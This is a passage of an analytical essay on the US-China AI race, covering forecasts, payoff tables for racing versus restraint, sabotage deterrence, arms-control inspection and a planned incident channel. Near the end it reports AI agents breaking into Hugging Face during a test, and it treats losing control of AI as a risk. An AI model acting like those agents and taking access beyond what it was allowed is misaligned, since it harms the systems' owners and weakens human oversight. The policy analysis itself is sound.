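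The best evidence comes from numerical forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and for *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. One question was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. Two companies' systems did it in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI scores on several standard tests. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute reports that recent results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

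AI researchers' forecasts have moved in the same direction. In a 2022 survey, they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the larger 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, the date was 2047. A thirteen-year change in one year suggests that the respondents had little basis for either date.

Interests can also encourage people to doubt that AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If he is right, there is less reason to keep chips from China, which suits an administration that wants to sell them. Nothing had proved the idea wrong, because most people who expect AGI soon had also predicted a few years without it.

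AI companies have often predicted progress too early. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later the share was a little over 80% at his own company, which probably uses AI for programming more than almost any other. His error was much smaller than that of the planners of the 1980s, and he was closer to the truth than most of the people who mocked his forecast.

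Forecasters' past underestimates of AI progress are good evidence that AI could improve faster than governments expect. They are much weaker evidence that a lead would be decisive, because the forecasters were predicting test scores rather than relations between states. The atomic bomb worked, contrary to Leahy's prediction, but Byrnes still misjudged what it would do for American diplomacy.

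## What do these expectations do to the chances of restraint?

A false belief about a weapon can do as much harm as a true one. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely because American leaders believed that Saddam Hussein had stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons, which he did not, and that he was trying to build nuclear ones. Governments that expect a decisive advantage from AI may reject limits on it, or attack a rival's data centres, even if no such advantage exists.

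The history of chemical weapons suggests that governments give up weapons more readily when they expect little from them. Gas caused only about 1% of military deaths in the First World War. It drifts with the wind, masks and suits can protect troops from it, and attackers have to wear the same clumsy gear to advance through it. In the Second World War, both sides in Europe stockpiled gas but did not use it on the battlefield, largely because each feared retaliation. By the end of the Cold War, many armed forces saw their stocks as an expensive nuisance, and the great powers had better weapons for almost any purpose. Nearly every state joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Public disgust also helped, though it is hard to say how much. But the nuclear powers that signed kept their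 nuclear weapons, which are far more destructive and which they value highly. Egypt, which has no nuclear weapons and borders nuclear-armed Israel, has never signed.

### How a decisive prize changes the calculation

Suppose that two states can each hold back in AI or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome looks to a government that expects AI to bring an edge, and to one that expects it to bring a decisive advantage.

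| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expecting an edge | Expecting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 10 | 10 |
| Race | Hold back | 12 | 100 |
| Hold back | Race | 7 | −100 |
| Race | Race | 8 | 0 |

If the advantage is decisive, the winner gets 100 and the loser −100. Two racers have even chances, so each gets 0 on average. With either expectation, a government does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same structure to describe how supporters of racing see the world.

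An agreement is harder to sustain when a state expects a decisive advantage than when it expects only an edge. With only an edge at stake, cheating gains the state 2 points, rather than 90, so the threat of losing some trade might be enough to deter it. That threat is much weaker against a state that expects a decisive advantage, because other states could not enforce a penalty once it dominated them.

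Inspectors would also have to be much better. Suppose they catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for the other state to start racing too. Cheating doesn't pay if

edge: 8*d* + 12(1 − *d*) < 10, so *d* must exceed 50%

decisive advantage: 0*d* + 100(1 − *d*) < 10, so *d* must exceed 90%.

Only one side needs to expect a decisive advantage for both to race. If American leaders expect one and race for it, Chinese leaders who expect only an edge still do slightly better by racing (8 points) than by holding back (7 points).

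### Attacking first

A government that fears a rival's victory can also try to prevent it by force. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND calls this *preventive attack* and considers it the path to war most relevant to the AGI race. Targets could include data centres, chip factories, power stations or researchers, and methods could range from missiles to sabotage and assassination. A state that had already built AGI might also attack to stop others from catching up.

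Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how soon it arrives or what it can do. A leader who wrongly thinks that a rival's AI will soon be able to disarm his country's nuclear forces has the same motive to strike as one who is right. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders were desperate enough to start a disastrous war. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AGI race would be similarly desperate.

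There are good reasons to doubt that they would attack. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, but decided against it even though China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal the results and put them to better use, a plan that an attack would spoil.

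But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Neither government now spends or trades as if it expected a decisive advantage, so a preventive attack seems unlikely, though that could change quickly if their beliefs changed.

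Mueller therefore advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate AGI's capabilities to an insecure rival. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is the kind of statement he warns against. He concedes that even a careful American government would have trouble lowering expectations, because AI companies have a strong incentive to attract investment by raising them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance, and hope that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by deterring such bids. They call this system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals might begin by spying on an AI project and secretly spoiling its training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb its data centres if all else failed. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities, so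 that an attack on one would be less likely to lead to a wider war.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and a government hopes never to carry out its threat to retaliate. With AI, a government would have to decide from incomplete intelligence whether a rival's training run was a bid for dominance or just the next commercial model. It might be too late to act if it waited for certainty, but acting on suspicion might start a war over an ordinary commercial model.

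Critics also disagree about whether sabotage would work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no AI project can currently fend off a determined state, and that an attack could halt work at a data centre almost immediately. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough. Stopping one data centre is much easier than stopping a national programme with dozens. Mueller notes that American AI development is so large and spread out among private companies that the government would struggle to keep it vulnerable even if it wanted to reassure China.

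Retaliation in kind might not prevent sabotage either. Mueller compares the problem to chess, where a losing player may give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. If China were far behind, it might accept losing its own data centres in order to destroy better American ones.

The proposal also depends on states believing that advanced AI could let a rival dominate them, which is the same belief that makes the race dangerous. Without it, a state would be unlikely to risk war with a nuclear power to prevent what it saw as only a small advantage, so its threat to do so would not be credible. A state that did fear domination might well carry out the threat, but it would also have the strongest reason to race in secret.

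### Why AI is hard to inspect

An agreement to hold back would be safer than mutual threats, but each side would have to know that the other was keeping it. In the same volume as Mueller, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian AI look almost the same and both are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the country's army. But to check what an AI model is for, they might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which could expose both military weaknesses and trade secrets.

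Vaynman and Volpe therefore give up on controlling AI itself and propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. The cartel would keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Members might digitally watermark their military systems, run them on special chips and separate networks, or require them to explain their decisions in a form people can check. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to buy its military technology.

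Such differences can come from policy as well as physics. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos, while most space rockets still stood above ground and used liquid fuel, so outsiders could tell the two apart.

Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join an AI agreement for commercial reasons. American chemical companies had an incentive to join the Chemical Weapons Convention because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments are big customers for AI, so they could exert similar pressure. At the moment the Pentagon is exerting the opposite pressure, because it wants its forces to use the newest commercial models almost immediately.

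The cartel's most serious limitation is that it could work only if the first state to reach AGI did not gain a massive advantage that let it eliminate its adversaries. Vaynman and Volpe say this in a footnote, adding that a secret lead would have to be short and the gain from cheating small. Their proposal therefore assumes that AI would give the leading state only a limited advantage. If governments expect more than that, or merely suspect it, the temptation to cheat may be too strong for any cartel to hold.

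Vaynman and Volpe may be too pessimistic about one kind of inspection. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of chips, and inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use without reading any code. These checks could help enforce a limit on the largest training runs, though they would not show what the chips were doing. Rendall and colleagues warn that such limits would not last, because better algorithms will probably let people eventually build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

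### Could the same fear favour restraint?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions people use to justify a race are good reasons to avoid one, although a belief in decisive advantage has so far seemed to make restraint almost hopeless. If superintelligence would let one state dominate the others, a race to build it could provoke a preventive war, and the winner might lose control of it. Even if the winner kept control, a government with that much power could destroy democracy at home. They think the two countries face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

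The earlier numbers can show when this is right. Suppose that each state that races has a 20% chance of losing control of its AI, and that this would be four times as bad for everyone as being dominated by a rival, or −400. If both race, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. For a government that expects a decisive advantage, the payoffs become

both hold back: 10

race alone: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0

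both race: 0.64 × 0 − 0.36 × 400 = −144

hold back alone: −0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = −160.

Racing alone is now worse than joint restraint, so a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 62% likely to do the same. If losing control were more than five times as bad as being dominated, the government should hold back whatever its rival did. If losing control were less than three and a half times as bad, racing would again be the better choice whatever its rival did.

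The argument therefore depends on what leaders fear most. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War preferred nuclear war to communism. An official who thinks engineers will solve the control problem will also see little reason to hold back. Katzke and Futerman are right that their opponents' assumptions make a race dangerous, but a government can expect a decisive advantage from AI without believing that racing for it is dangerous.

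Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race would make the danger worse. Much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when it is. If racing doubled the speed of AI development, researchers would also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaced it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also stress that a country's choice affects its rival's, since an American race would give China a reason to join and American restraint might help keep it out.

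Some cooperation is possible even without trust. Neither country wants the other to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent it. According to Rendall and colleagues, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI safety methods may be harder to share, because a technique that makes a model more obedient can also make it more useful to an army.

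### "Pacing" and the lead over China

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic tried to combine restraint with staying ahead. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and eventually cooperating with other countries. But he argued that democracies should slow down by no more than the length of their lead. In a passage that Qian quotes, he warned that if they slowed more, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

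If American companies have a lead of eight months and Chinese progress continues at its present speed, they could stop for eight months or work at half speed for sixteen without falling behind. They could probably slow down for longer, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models that they would slow down too. Still, the rule allows only a temporary slowdown unless China also agrees to one.

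Amodei also wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible" to leave room for pacing. People in Washington gave Qian the same reason for wanting stricter chip controls. This reasoning makes sense for a government that fears losing control but doesn't trust China. But China may see the controls as part of a bid for dominance, and so be less willing to join the international agreement that Amodei also wants. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down, because no lead ever feels large enough.

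The news agency ANI reports that Sam Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. Those evaluators could find dangers, but the commitment does not oblige either company to slow down.

Trump rejected the idea. On 26 September, the day after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Three days later he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Indian news agency IANS, the accord is one page long and has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding. The companies are to maintain internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to make sure they fix problems. These measures could make AI safer, but they do not limit how fast the companies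 develop AI or how powerful they make it.

The administration's position is easiest to explain if the administration expects AI to provide an edge, but not a decisive one, and doesn't much fear losing control of it. The administration could instead believe in a decisive advantage and want to win it, but then its willingness to sell chips to China would be harder to understand.

### The US-China dialogue

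During Xi's visit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the official announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the dialogue "Super Intelligence", while Beijing's English text called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The agreement was one of eight points, which also included tariff cuts. Official talks on AI had resumed only in May, after a break that began in 2024.

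The channel could prevent a particularly dangerous mistake, in which one government takes an accident for a preventive attack. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. If agents like these broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might make that mistake. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo suggests that unauthorised access by an AI agent is a likely reason to use the channel. Kyle Chan gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A warning would be useful in such cases even if the two governments disagreed completely about what AI will do for the leading country.

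Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought these modest results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He said China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up, which makes cooperation harder. The Cold War offers an encouraging precedent, though a slow one. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree on their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles until 1972.

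On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that work on the dialogue had begun. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command of them. Such exchanges would go further than warning each other about accidents, but he was describing a plan. It is unclear whether the round of talks promised for November has taken place.

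The September announcement did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Triolo said each country would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The Super Intelligence Force is still considering whether American law should require laboratories to report security breaches. Without such a rule, Washington may not learn of an incident in time to warn Beijing.
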